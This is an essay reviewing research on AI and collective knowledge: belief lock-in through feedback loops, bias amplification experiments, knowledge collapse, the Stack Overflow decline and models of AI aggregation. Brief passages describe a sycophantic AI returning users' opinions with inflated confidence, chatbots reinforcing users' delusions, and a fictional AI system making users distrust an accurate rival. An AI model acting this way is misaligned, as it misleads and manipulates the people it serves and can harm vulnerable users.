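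Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't derive from human opinion counteract lock-in, but they leave open how these forces interact with the loop. In their model, lock-in ends if trust falls below the threshold, but not if users merely receive a steady supply of extra evidence, because the loop's confidence grows exponentially and always overtakes it. If the 100 users and the AI spend 50 rounds at a trust of 0.12, and trust on both sides then drops to 0.09, the loop's accumulated confidence shrinks by a tenth each round. After roughly 90 rounds it is back where it began, and private evidence takes over. Qiu and colleagues extend their proof to trust that changes slowly, but only if it stays above the threshold, so lock-in is permanent only if the population never learns to discount the AI.

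People can learn to resist an AI's errors to a degree, at least when they are warned about them. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked participants to diagnose a fictitious disease from the colours of cells in tissue samples, with help from an AI that repeatedly made the same kind of mistake. Participants then diagnosed 25 more samples alone. Participants who had been warned about AI errors followed fewer bad suggestions and carried less of the AI's bias into the later samples. Telling them the AI was "20% wrong" protected them better than telling them it was "80% correct". But in the third experiment, even warned participants made more errors than people who had worked without the AI, on a task that was easy enough to do unaided.

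Another remedy is to have the AI track where each report came from, so that it doesn't count a repeated report as new evidence. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests this on language models with simulated people, who pass on the AI's reports more often the more they trust them. With one model, the average number of times they passed on its reports fell from 5.4 to 4.5. The simulation labels every report with its origin, information that ordinary web text lacks.

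### What simulated people can show

The mathematical model represents beliefs as numbers. To see whether something similar happens with beliefs in ordinary language, Qiu and colleagues used GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to simulate 100 people. GPT-4.1-Nano also played an authority whom the simulated people consulted. They believed the authority had expertise, but it got its beliefs from them.

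They ran the simulation on four topics from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. One topic was whether population decline is good for future young people, and another was whether history will judge US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg a failure for not retiring after her second cancer diagnosis. In each round, the authority read agents' beliefs and stated one of its own, and the agents then updated theirs. Another model, GPT-4.1, scored every belief from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

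Over 200 rounds, the agents' beliefs converged near one end of the scale on all four topics, at about 0.1 or 0.9. In the run on Ginsburg, the agents began in two camps, with an average near 0.5, and finished around 0.9. The pattern held across eight runs with different topics and starting beliefs.

Some of this probably comes from the instructions. The prompt forbade agents to call the question complex and demanded an "unambiguous stance" in fewer than ten words, which would push them away from the middle of the scale even without a feedback loop. Copying also eliminates variety, even if no one becomes more confident. If 100 people start evenly split between two beliefs, and in every round each copies a randomly chosen member of the group, one belief dies out after about 140 rounds on average. So convergence within 200 rounds is weak evidence for the mechanism in the mathematical model.

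The simulation also leaves out fresh evidence, the other half of that model. Its agents never measured anything or learned a new fact, so it could not show whether a locked-in population would resist correction. Qiu and colleagues say they want to study this next. The four topics also have no answers that anyone could mark as true or false.

Such agents may also update their opinions differently from people. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) compared six language models with 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments and updated their opinions. Five of the six models showed no consistent bias in predicting a participant's new opinion when they received the real starting opinion, but they failed when they had to generate the starting opinion themselves. All six also changed opinions more often than people did, though by smaller amounts,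 and failed to predict which comments people would find convincing. The lock-in simulation is more credible for having begun with opinions from real Reddit posts, but from the second round on, its agents were updating opinions that a model had written. An excess of small changes, repeated 200 times, could shift a group's opinions substantially.

The simulation can show that a group could reach near-unanimity by consulting an authority whose only information comes from the group. To find evidence that something similar happens among people, Qiu and colleagues looked for a loss of variety in real ChatGPT conversations after each model update.

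### The loop in the laboratory

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports the best-known experiments with human participants, which involved 1,401 people in total. In the main experiment, a small bias passed from people to an AI and then to new people.

Researchers showed 50 participants arrays of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 answers. The network answered "more sad" for 65% of new arrays.

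The network exaggerated the bias because people's answers were noisy. When a learner can't predict individual answers well, it can still improve its score by leaning towards the more common one. Glickman and Sharot checked this by training the network on other labels. Trained on accurate labels with a 3-point bias, it also showed a 3-point bias, but trained on random labels with the same slight bias, it called every array sad. The network trained on people's answers was more biased than the people but slightly more accurate, at 66% against 63%. Anyone who compared the two on accuracy alone would have preferred the AI and missed that most of its errors were in the same direction.

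Fifty new participants then did the task. Before interacting with the AI, they answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. Then, over 300 trials, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could change theirs. They picked up the AI's bias in their own judgments, as the answers they gave before seeing the AI's on each trial drifted to 56.3% "more sad" on average and reached 61.4% in the last block.

When people replaced the network in the same chain, the bias did not grow. Participants who had studied the first group's answers said "more sad" 54.8% of the time, not significantly more often than the first group. The participants who then interacted with them showed no learned bias.

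The researchers also swapped the labels. People changed their answer in 33% of disagreements with the AI, but in only 17% when they thought the same AI was a person. When human answers were labelled "AI", people changed their answer 32% of the time, compared with 11% when they knew the answers were human. In Boissin and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the label made no detectable difference to the effect of arguments. Perhaps people rely on the source when they see only an answer, but can judge an argument on its content. Participants still kept their own answer in two-thirds of disagreements with the AI, which doesn't suggest that they trusted it more than themselves.

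In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. An algorithm that overestimated by about 25 points raised their average bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points. An accurate algorithm reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. The biased algorithm influenced people as much as the accurate one, but they thought it had influenced them less. A third experiment used the image generator Stable Diffusion, which depicted financial managers as white men in 85% of its pictures. After seeing such pictures, participants picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager 38% of the time, up from 32%. The rate did not rise in a comparison group that saw abstract patterns.

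These experiments support the claims that an AI can magnify a human bias and that people can absorb the result. They did not test the full feedback loop, because nobody retrained the network on the answers of the people it had influenced. It is therefore unknown whether a second round would raise the bias from 61% to 80% or whether the bias would level off. People also seemed to correct themselves with practice when no AI was involved, since the bias in the first group fell from 6.7 points in the first block of trials to 1.9 points afterwards. The results with the accurate algorithm show that the same process can also spread accuracy.

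No independent team seems to have repeated the face experiment, although Glickman and Sharot replicated several of their own results. The closest later work is *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025). In four experiments, 782 people chose character traits to fit their first impressions of strangers' faces, first alone and then with what they took to be an AI's recommendations. Recommendations that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped. Recommendations that contradicted the stereotypes cancelled the bias and even reversed it. The second experiment reproduced the key findings of the first with participants from a different recruitment platform.

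However, stereotyped advice influenced participants' choices more than advice that challenged stereotypes. If this is true more widely, an AI that errs in the direction people already lean will do more harm than an equally wrong AI that leans the other way. The lock-in hypothesis depends on this being so. Advice that challenged stereotypes became more persuasive when it came with an explanation from GPT-3.5, so giving reasons may narrow the gap.

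### Private loops and rival groups

Qiu and colleagues argue that adapting models to individual users, as developers now try to do, only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. Their formula does allow lock-in between one user and one AI, but it requires far more trust than in a large group, because N−1 is 1 and λ1λ2 must therefore exceed 1. A sycophantic AI could push λ1λ2 above 1 by returning the user's opinion with more confidence than the user expressed, which amounts to a λ1 above 1.

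Something like this may already happen to a few people. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) analysed chat logs from people who had shown delusional thinking. A statistical model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the user was the main driver. Users caused sharp, short-lived rises in delusional content, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. This is evidence of a feedback loop outside the laboratory that runs within conversations and needs no retraining. But the logs came only from people with delusional thinking, so they can't show how common such loops are.

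*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar "trust trap" for values. When an AI fits a user's preferences well, the user trusts it and relies on it more, and its influence then keeps the user's preferences as they were when the AI learned them. The user could override the AI, but would first have to notice that it was out of date, which is harder when the AI always seems to agree.

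Rival groups might also each entrench their beliefs with their own AI. Gooen (2025) imagines this in *A Sketch of AI-Driven Epistemic Lock-In*, a short piece he labels speculative fiction. In his scenario for 2028, Trump's supporters use one reasoning system, the far left uses another, and people in the middle use a third. A more accurate system exists, but it is slow, expensive and unpleasant to talk to, and one of its rivals has become good at making users distrust it.

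At first the accurate system wins bets against the others. The rivals then come to match it on precise, near-term facts, where mistakes would lose them money, and develop worldviews that are very hard to test or in which the bets don't matter. Each system also competes for uncommitted people, who are easier to win over than another group's loyal members. Eventually most people are locked into one system or another.

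In the lock-in model's terms, each group has its own feedback loop and gives no trust to the other groups' AIs, so each keeps whatever errors it started with. Measuring the variety of views across the whole population would not reveal this, because the groups would still disagree with one another. Testing accuracy on questions with quick answers might not reveal it either, because in Gooen's story those are the questions on which all the systems agree.

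## The case that AI answers reduce the production of new knowledge

In the lock-in model, people keep measuring the world for themselves however much they trust the AI. In reality, gathering evidence takes effort, and someone who can get a good answer from a chatbot may not bother. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, argue that this can leave everyone worse off in the long run, even if the AI's advice is accurate and nobody double counts anything. The worst outcome is knowledge collapse, the loss of a community's shared knowledge. (*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* uses the phrase differently, for a loss of variety as AI answers cluster around the most common views.)

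### How good advice can leave everyone worse off

AI advice can leave everyone worse off even when each person chooses well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that studying a subject takes 1 unit of effort, gives the student 3 units of benefit, and gives other people 1 unit in total, perhaps because the student writes up what they learned. If everyone studies, each person gets 3 from their own study and 1 from other people's, minus 1 for the effort, and so ends with 3. Now suppose an AI offers everyone advice worth 2.5 that takes no effort to get. Studying would add only 0.5 to that and still take 1 unit of effort, so everyone stops. They also lose the benefit of each other's work, and each person ends with 2.5 instead of 3.

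Improving the AI would eventually solve the problem in this example, because everyone would be better off than before once its free advice was worth more than 3, but it can make things worse in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, where the advice loses value as shared knowledge goes out of date.

In the model, general knowledge, such as how a disease works, is useful to everyone, while context-specific knowledge, such as a patient's symptoms, concerns one person's case. In every period, each person estimates two unknown numbers, one for each kind of knowledge. An estimate is good enough if it is within 1 of the true value.

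1. The general number drifts at random, because new diseases, treatments and financial products keep appearing. Old knowledge therefore becomes less reliable over time.
2. Knowing one's own case is worth nothing without general knowledge. A doctor who has noted every symptom but misunderstands the disease can't treat it.
3. Effort produces both kinds of knowledge at once. Someone who works on their own problem gets evidence about their case, and also adds a little public evidence about the general number. The community pools this public evidence and passes it on.
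4. One person's contribution is too small to affect their own results, so people decide how hard to work by looking only at what they will learn about their own case.
5. The AI gives each person extra evidence about their case. In the basic version, it adds nothing to general knowledge.

Write X for the precision of general knowledge (1 divided by the variance, as in the lock-in model), e for each person's effort, I for the number of people who pool their evidence, λ for the public evidence that a unit of effort produces, and Σ² for the variance that drift adds in each period. Then

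1 / (X next period) = 1 / (X + λ × I × e) + Σ²

People's effort to learn makes general knowledge more precise, while changes in the world make it less precise over time. People make more effort when there is more general knowledge, because knowing their own case is then useful more often. They make less effort when AI advice is more accurate, because further evidence about a case helps less when they already have plenty.

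Suppose drift adds 0.1 to the variance each period, and people's study normally holds the variance at 0.2. Their estimates of the general number are then good enough 97% of the time. If everyone stops studying, that figure falls to 64% after ten periods and 25% after a hundred. It keeps falling towards zero, and advice about individual cases becomes useless as it does.

### Tipping points and the best level of accuracy

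Whether knowledge collapses completely depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the reward for it falls. Economists measure this by elasticity, the percentage change in effort for each 1% change in its reward. If the elasticity is below 4, the community always keeps some general knowledge, but it keeps less as the AI becomes more accurate.

If the elasticity is above 4, a community sustains its knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point. Below that point, less knowledge makes effort less rewarding, and less effort reduces knowledge further. A more accurate AI raises the tipping point, and beyond a certain accuracy no starting stock of knowledge is large enough. The change can be sudden, because the level of knowledge a community can sustain is still well above zero just before that accuracy is reached.

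An elasticity of 4 is high. It means a 10% cut in the reward for learning reduces learning by about a third. Acemoglu and colleagues note that professional standards, such as compulsory years of medical training, make effort less elastic. Volunteers who answer strangers' questions online have no such requirements and can stop at any time.

More accurate advice can reduce welfare even where complete collapse is impossible. Improvements in accuracy help people's current decisions less as the advice nears perfection, while each further loss of general knowledge hurts more because less of it remains. Under a technical condition on how much people already know about their own cases, welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some level and then falls.

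Near-perfect advice could leave people with almost nothing, even though a chatbot that interprets someone's symptoms also supplies the textbook medicine behind the interpretation. If people have stopped doing the research behind general knowledge, the advice will go wrong whether the doctor or the AI holds that knowledge. The argument therefore depends on whether AI can keep general knowledge up to date by itself.

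In this model, better pooling of what people learn, as through forums, open archives and search engines, always helps. Each person's work reaches more people, and the richer stock of knowledge makes everyone's effort more worthwhile. However, the gains diminish steeply. With an elasticity of 5, a very large community must become about 12 times larger to withstand one more unit of precision in the AI's advice, roughly the difference between advice that is good enough 84% of the time and 92% of the time.

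### The decline of Stack Overflow

All of this is theory, from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed. The most relevant evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site for programmers. The site fits the model well because programmers ask questions to fix their own programs, and the answers stay online for everyone else.

*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT was less likely to affect. Two were programming sites for Russia and China, where OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT, and two were for mathematics, which ChatGPT was then poor at. Over the six months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites, and the gap reached about 25% by the end.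 The paper treats 25% as a lower bound, since ChatGPT probably drew some people away from the other sites too.

*The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tracked questions about 30 programming languages for three years after the release. By the end, the number of questions was about 80% below what the earlier trend predicted, and it has kept falling since. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 969 new questions on Stack Overflow in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022 and a peak of 207,169 in March 2014. These counts leave out deleted questions, and older questions have had longer to be deleted, so the real decline is probably steeper.

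AI is only one cause of the decline. The monthly number of questions had already fallen by almost half from its peak when ChatGPT was released, and Poleg points out in *Questions Humans Still Ask* that a 2023 moderator strike also disrupted the figures. Newcomers had complained of hostile treatment for years (PPC Land, 2026), though the site still received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022. Nobody can now repeat the comparison with unaffected sites, because capable AI models have since reached Russia and China and become much better at mathematics. AI's share of the whole decline is therefore uncertain, but the early comparison makes it hard to believe it was small.

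A Stack Overflow executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) replies that people have changed how they reach knowledge, but that the knowledge itself has not disappeared. The archive does remain, with about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. But it gains fewer than a thousand questions a month, and because programming tools change constantly, it will describe more and more tools that nobody uses.

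### Were the lost contributions worth having?

In the first six months, Stack Overflow lost more than beginners' questions that its archive already answered. Losing only those would have done the community little harm. Posts by people who had posted up to 100 times before fell by about a fifth relative to the comparison sites, and posts by more experienced users fell by about 15%, while posts by first-time users fell by only 8%. Readers' votes on posts, a rough measure of quality, hardly changed. However, *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* (Burtch, Lee and Chen, 2024), which used a different method, found a sharp fall among new users, and del Rio-Chanona and colleagues say that the disagreement remains unresolved.

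Over a longer period, AI replaced routine questions first. Han and colleagues used a language model to grade 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. The share of basic questions fell from about a third to 7%, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%. Easy questions disappeared mainly from topics that Stack Overflow already covered extensively. Programmers still asked about newer subjects. The share of questions about OpenAI's programming interface, for example, rose nearly 19-fold.

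The grades are rough. Four trained people agreed unanimously on only 124 of the 324 questions they rated, and the researchers checked the model against those clear cases. A bigger reason not to find these results reassuring is that hard questions made up a larger share of a much smaller total. If 15% of the questions in November 2022 were advanced, there were about 16,000 advanced questions that month. Even if all 969 questions in September 2026 were advanced, that would be a drop of about 94%.

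Programmers may still be solving those problems without publishing the solutions. *Coding Alone?*, a study of GitHub, where programmers share and discuss code, found that how much individuals produce is now less closely linked to how much they take part in public exchange. Exchanges that crossed the usual boundaries or formed new ties also declined, though by less. In the model's terms, some of the loss may therefore be in pooling rather than effort. A programmer who works through a rare bug with a chatbot may learn as much as before, but the solution stays in a private conversation that belongs to an AI company.

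### Why Wikipedia has held up better

Wikipedia shows much weaker effects. *Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (Reeves, Yin and Simperl, 2024) compared twelve language editions before and after ChatGPT's release. It found no evidence of an effect on the number of edits or editors, although views may have grown less in languages where ChatGPT was available.

*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025) compares articles with one another because averages could hide losses on particular subjects. The study had GPT-3.5 write its own versions of 2,206 popular articles created since January 2020 and measured how closely they matched the originals. If ChatGPT was replacing Wikipedia, the articles it could imitate well should have lost the most views and edits. Among articles up to six months old, those that matched well lost about 29,000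 monthly views relative to the rest. They also lost about seven monthly edits, but that result was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

Even the result for views should be read with caution. Activity on the articles that ChatGPT could imitate barely changed, and the gap appeared because activity on the others rose. GPT-3.5's training data also ended in September 2021, while every article under six months old after ChatGPT's release dated from June 2022 or later. Many of the articles it imitated badly were therefore probably about recent events, which attract readers regardless of ChatGPT. Acemoglu and colleagues, two of whom also worked on this study, cite it as evidence that people both read and write fewer articles of the kind ChatGPT can imitate, but its evidence on writing is only suggestive.

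The study ended in November 2023, and more people use chatbots now. PPC Land reports that human traffic to Wikipedia has since fallen by 8% in a year, while automated visits rose. Editing may also decline if volunteers become discouraged as their audience shrinks. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) describes the research on participation as mixed, because AI makes it easier for newcomers to start editing but raises the standard others expect of them.

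The model probably explains why the two sites differ. People post on Stack Overflow because they need an answer, and a chatbot can now give them one. People rarely write Wikipedia articles to answer their own questions. AI should therefore reduce contributions most where people contribute in the course of solving their own problems, and least where they contribute because they enjoy it or want to help.

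### Can AI replace what people stop producing?

AI can also make human effort more productive. Acemoglu and colleagues mention its help in designing proteins and in giving customer service agents background information. They extend their model so that a more accurate AI also pools human knowledge better. General knowledge still declines as accuracy grows, provided that pooling improves by less than a certain factor for each unit of precision. That factor is about 12 when the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is 5, and about 1.65 when the elasticity is 1. So where people's effort responds only moderately to its reward, a modest improvement in pooling may be enough to prevent the decline.

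In a second extension, the AI itself produces some evidence about the general number, so shared knowledge never falls to zero. Acemoglu and colleagues stress that human effort still declines as advice becomes more accurate, but the amount of knowledge left can be large. In the earlier example with drift of 0.1, suppose people stop studying altogether and the AI produces a fifth as much evidence as they did. In the long run, estimates of the general number are then good enough 90% of the time, compared with 97% before. If the AI produces only a fiftieth as much, the figure is 67%.

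The same arithmetic applies to people who would go on learning no matter what the AI offered. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the people in the model are identical and live in separate generations, and that adding overlapping generations and differences between people would change its conclusions about collapse. The objection seems right about total collapse. If a fifth of the old effort came from enthusiasts who never stopped, their effort would hold the figure at 90%, just as the machine-generated data does. The loss would remain, because everyone else would still ignore how their own learning benefits others.

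How much AI can contribute depends largely on whether a machine can check its claims. Acemoglu and colleagues give examples of programs that mastered Go by playing against themselves, found faster ways to multiply matrices, and proved theorems with the help of proof assistants, which check every step of a formal proof. In such fields the AI can try millions of ideas and keep the ones that pass. Anyone can rerun the check instead of trusting the developer. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, and a proof in ordinary prose needs expert readers. A proved theorem also stays true, so mathematics is largely free of the drift that makes knowledge decay in the model.

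Other fields need fresh observation. Reasoning about old medical papers won't reveal whether a new drug damages the liver in one patient in ten thousand. Without such observations, an AI that learns from its own output has nothing to correct its errors, and may deteriorate in what researchers call model collapse. AI can suggest which observations to make and help analyse them, but people or instruments still have to make them. Programming falls between the two. An AI can run code to see whether it works, but it can't learn from old documentation that a company has changed its software.

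Companies can pay for observations that people no longer provide for free. OpenAI has made agreements with Stack Overflow and Reddit, and Han and colleagues describe a scheme in which members of the public collect training data for robots by wearing cameras while they cook and clean. Payment may keep AI supplied with evidence, but that evidence does not have to become public.

### Should regulators limit the accuracy of AI advice?

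Acemoglu and colleagues derive a policy for communities whose shared knowledge is at risk of collapse. A regulator would suspend personalised AI advice until shared knowledge had recovered past the tipping point, then allow it permanently with random noise added to limit its accuracy. A community that still had enough knowledge could skip the suspension. *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary by the MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, presents the same two phases as an option for policymakers.

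In the model, the policy is the best of those that eventually settle on a fixed limit, but only because the measure is average welfare over an endless future. A suspension of any finite length does not change that average, so the harm to patients who went without useful advice for ten years would not count against the policy.

The policy also works only if people know that the advice has become less accurate. In the model they always know, so they respond by learning more. A patient who didn't know would trust the advice as before, learn nothing extra and make more mistakes. Patients who did know might instead switch to an unrestricted AI from another country.

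Setting the limit would be even harder. In very large communities with an elasticity above 4, the best accuracy is more than four-fifths of the way to the accuracy that causes complete collapse. A regulator who overestimated the best accuracy by a quarter could therefore cause the collapse that the limit was meant to prevent, while one who set the limit too low would needlessly withhold good advice. Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity for any real field. If it is below 4, there is no tipping point, and the problem is much less urgent.

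Rewarding people for what they contribute addresses the neglected benefit more directly. In the opening illustration, a payment of slightly more than 0.5 for studying, funded by an equal tax on everyone, would bring back study and return everyone to 3. Reducing the value of the AI's advice to below 2 would do the same, but people who can't study would get worse advice.

Better pooling also has the advantage of raising welfare in the model whatever the elasticity. With users' consent, AI companies could turn conversations that solve new problems into public pages, much as Stack Overflow did by default. But they have little incentive to do so. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out, exclusive access to what users type gives the leading companies an advantage over new competitors, and this advantage grows as public sources shrink.

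## The case that the effect depends on how the AI is trained and updated

A fourth view is that the same kind of AI can leave a group better or worse informed than no AI at all, depending on whose beliefs developers train it on, how quickly they update it, and whether a single system serves everyone. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the most precise version of this view. Two of the researchers, Daron Acemoglu and Asuman Ozdaglar, also worked on the knowledge collapse model. Their model here is about what an AI aggregator does with the evidence a group already has, not whether people choose to gather it.

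### How groups average their beliefs

The working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, builds on a model of social learning that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. In the model, everyone starts with an estimate of some number. In each round, each person replaces their estimate with a weighted average of their own and those of the people they listen to, using weights that never change. If everyone can influence everyone else, at least indirectly, and a technical condition rules out endless cycling, the group ends up with the same estimate.

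In an invented example, A and B start with estimates of 0 and 1 and revise them in rounds. Each round, A gives a weight of 0.9 to A's own estimate and 0.1 to B's, while B gives 0.3 to A's and 0.7 to B's own. Their estimates are 0.1 and 0.7 after one round, 0.16 and 0.52 after two, and eventually both settle at 0.25. A's starting estimate counts three times as much as B's in the result because B gives A three times as much weight as A gives B. If their evidence was equally good, the best estimate would have been the plain average, 0.5.

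Acemoglu and colleagues call the distance between the belief a group settles on and the plain average of its original evidence the learning gap. Here it is 0.25. The gap measures wasted evidence rather than error. The group could still happen to settle on the truth, but wasting evidence increases error on average. If the two people's errors are independent, their settled belief is only as accurate as a plain average of evidence from 1.6 people.

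### Adding an AI that learns from the group

Three quantities describe the AI:

- The training weights, α, are the shares that different people's beliefs have in what the AI learns. People who write a lot tend to have larger shares.
- Reliance, β, is the share of a person's belief that comes from the AI in each round.
- Persistence, ρ, is the share of the AI's previous answer that survives an update. A ρ near 1 means slow updating, and a ρ near 0 means fast updating.

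The model then has two rules:

a person's belief, next round = (1 − β) × (average of the people they listen to) + β × (the AI's answer)

the AI's answer, next round = ρ × (its last answer) + (1 − ρ) × (average of everyone's beliefs, weighted by α)

The AI has no evidence of its own. Its first answer is the weighted average of people's original estimates.

Suppose A and B each take half of their belief from an AI that learns from both of them equally. Its first answer is 0.5, the best possible. By then A and B have already talked once, and their average has fallen to 0.4 because B moved further than A. At its next update, a slow AI (ρ = 0.9) therefore goes from 0.5 to 0.49, while a fast one (ρ = 0.1) goes to 0.41. The slow AI's answer stays close to the original balance of evidence, while the fast AI's answer passes the distortion from A's influence back to the pair.

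| The AI learns from | Where they settle, slow AI | Where they settle, fast AI |
|---|---|---|
| A and B equally | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| A alone | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| B alone | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Without AI, the pair settles at 0.25, so an AI that learns from both of them helps at either updating speed, and one that learns from A alone hurts at either speed. In this example, the pair always ends up between 0.25 and the AI's first answer. The slow AI moves them 90% of the way to its first answer, and the fast one moves them 63% of the way, so slow updating makes the AI that learns from A alone more harmful. Slow updating is therefore not a safeguard in itself, because it increases the effect of the developers' choice of training weights and helps only if they choose well.

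### Why fast updating is hard to get right

If developers knew exactly who listened to whom and who relied on the AI, they could choose good training weights however fast the AI updated. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that in a fixed and known society of two groups, some range of weights always beats having no AI. But developers don't know these details precisely, and the details change. The paper's main theorem therefore concerns weights that help robustly, meaning that they reduce the learning gap across a whole range of social networks and patterns of reliance. Some range of weights does this if the AI's persistence (how slowly it updates) is above a certain threshold, but below that threshold no range does, however narrow.

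In the theorem, a majority and a minority each listen mostly to their own members. In an invented example, the majority is twice as large as the minority, and two people from the same group are 41 times as likely to be in contact as two people from different groups. The majority's evidence should have two-thirds of the influence on the final belief, but without AI it has 79%. The next table gives, for two extreme situations, the majority's share of the training weight that would bring this figure closer to two-thirds.

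| Who relies on the AI | Helpful share for the majority, fast AI (ρ = 0.1) | Helpful share for the majority, very slow AI (ρ = 0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| The minority completely, the majority not at all | 3% to 9% | 40% to 69% |
| The majority completely, the minority not at all | 92% to 98% | 58% to 82% |

Any share between 58% and 69% helps in both situations when the AI is very slow, but no share does when it is fast. When only the minority listens to a fast AI, what the AI learns from the majority overwrites the minority's beliefs within a few rounds, before much of the minority's evidence has reached anyone else. Only a tiny share for the majority prevents this. When only the majority listens, what the AI learns from the minority can overwrite the majority's beliefs, so the minority's share has to be tiny. A slow AI overwrites little in either case because it still largely repeats a summary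 of the original evidence.

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that the threshold is at least 0.5, and it can be much higher. It is about 0.98 if the majority is twice as large as the minority and contact within groups may be anywhere from 5 to 41 times as likely as contact between them. An AI at that threshold still gives its original answer half the weight after 34 rounds.

However, this test is demanding because the training weights have to work even if one group repeats whatever the AI says and the other ignores it. If both groups relied on the AI equally, weighting people by headcount would reduce the learning gap at every speed and every level of segregation. The impossibility therefore comes from unequal reliance. Younger adults do use chatbots far more than older ones, but developers can measure who uses their products and rule out the extremes. The theorem shows that nobody can guarantee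 in advance that a fast AI will help, but it doesn't show that a fast AI usually does harm.

### Why extra weight for a minority can backfire

Segregated groups overweight the majority. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, when reliance is equal and fairly low, training the AI mostly on the minority remedies this only at intermediate levels of segregation.

In this example, the majority is still twice the minority's size, so its fair share of influence is 67%. The AI gives 60% of its training weight to the minority, everyone takes 5% of their belief from the AI each round, and ρ is 0.5. If the groups mix freely, the majority already has its fair 67% without AI, and the AI lowers this to 64%. If contact within groups is 10 times as likely as contact between them, the AI lowers the majority's influence from 78% to 69%, which is much closer to its fair share. If it is 100 times as likely, the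 AI lowers the majority's influence from 80% to 52%, which is further from 67% than where it started.

The correction overshoots because the AI gains influence as the groups drift apart. When people rarely hear from the other group directly, they learn most of what they know about its views through the AI, so the AI's training weights largely determine the result. A tilt that suits a mildly divided country could badly distort beliefs in a deeply divided one, and developers might well use the same model in both.

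If both groups rely on the AI equally and the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving the majority more than 80% of the weight in training makes learning worse than it would be without AI. The harm grows steadily as the groups become more segregated.

### One global AI or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues also compare a single AI for everyone with local aggregators, which each cover one topic and learn only from people who know about it first-hand. A local aggregator can be a local newspaper, a professional body or a specialised AI. They prove that local aggregators reduce the learning gap on every topic, at any speed of updating. If a single AI then replaces them, learning gets worse on at least one topic.

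The model for this comparison has two topics and two groups, such as doctors who have evidence about a disease and farmers who have evidence about a crop. The right answer on each topic is 1, and people without evidence start with an estimate of 0, so their influence pulls the group's estimate away from the truth. A global AI uses the same training weights for both topics. If doctors end up with 70% of the influence, the learning gap is 0.3 on the disease and 0.7 on the crop, and the two gaps add up to 1 whatever the weights. Local aggregators can reduce both gaps. With contact within groups 10 times as likely as contact between them, twice as many doctors as farmers, and moderate reliance on AI, they might cut the gap from 0.22 to 0.09 on the disease and from 0.78 to 0.37 on the crop.

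The result depends heavily on the assumption that the global AI can't weigh people differently by topic. A real chatbot can learn that medical journals are a better guide to disease than farming forums are. Treating ignorance as a confident estimate of 0 also makes mixing look worse than it is, since a farmer who knows nothing about a disease can say so. The remaining problem is knowing whom to trust on each topic. Local aggregators avoid it only because the model assumes that each one learns from the right group. On disputed questions, identifying the people who really have the evidence may be the hardest part.

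### How far real AI systems fit the model

Evidence arrives only once in this model, before anyone talks, so anything the group loses through bad averaging is lost for good. This is why the speed of updating matters so much in the model. In reality new evidence keeps arriving, and slow updating has a drawback that the model leaves out. If a drug turns out to damage the liver, an AI that keeps 98% of its old answer at each update will go on recommending the drug for a long time.

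People in the model also average opinions mechanically, without exchanging reasons or noticing shared sources, and they never trust the AI less after it misleads them. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that later work let people choose more rationally how much weight to give each AI.

Another difficulty is that the model assumes everyone's errors are independent. Large groups with independent errors would hardly disagree, because the errors would cancel within each group. With 2,000 people in one group and 1,000 in the other, the learning gap in the case with 41-fold contact would typically be about half a percent of one person's typical error. Groups start far apart mostly because their members share sources, and therefore errors, which makes headcount the wrong standard for weighting them. If everyone in a group has made the same mistake, the group provides about as much evidence as one person,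 whatever its size, and a minority should get more weight than its share of the population.

The model also treats the AI as a neutral averager of opinions, but language models may not be neutral. *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (2026) let language models exchange opinions. They reached a consensus at about the speed DeGroot's model predicts, but the consensus depended surprisingly little on their starting opinions. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of models typically moved towards a particular position on each topic, usually within the first round of discussion. One model also tended to agree with statements whether they were worded positively or negatively. *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) compared several equations for predicting such exchanges. An equation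 that used only the models' starting opinions and a built-in bias, with no social influence, did about as well as the best ones.

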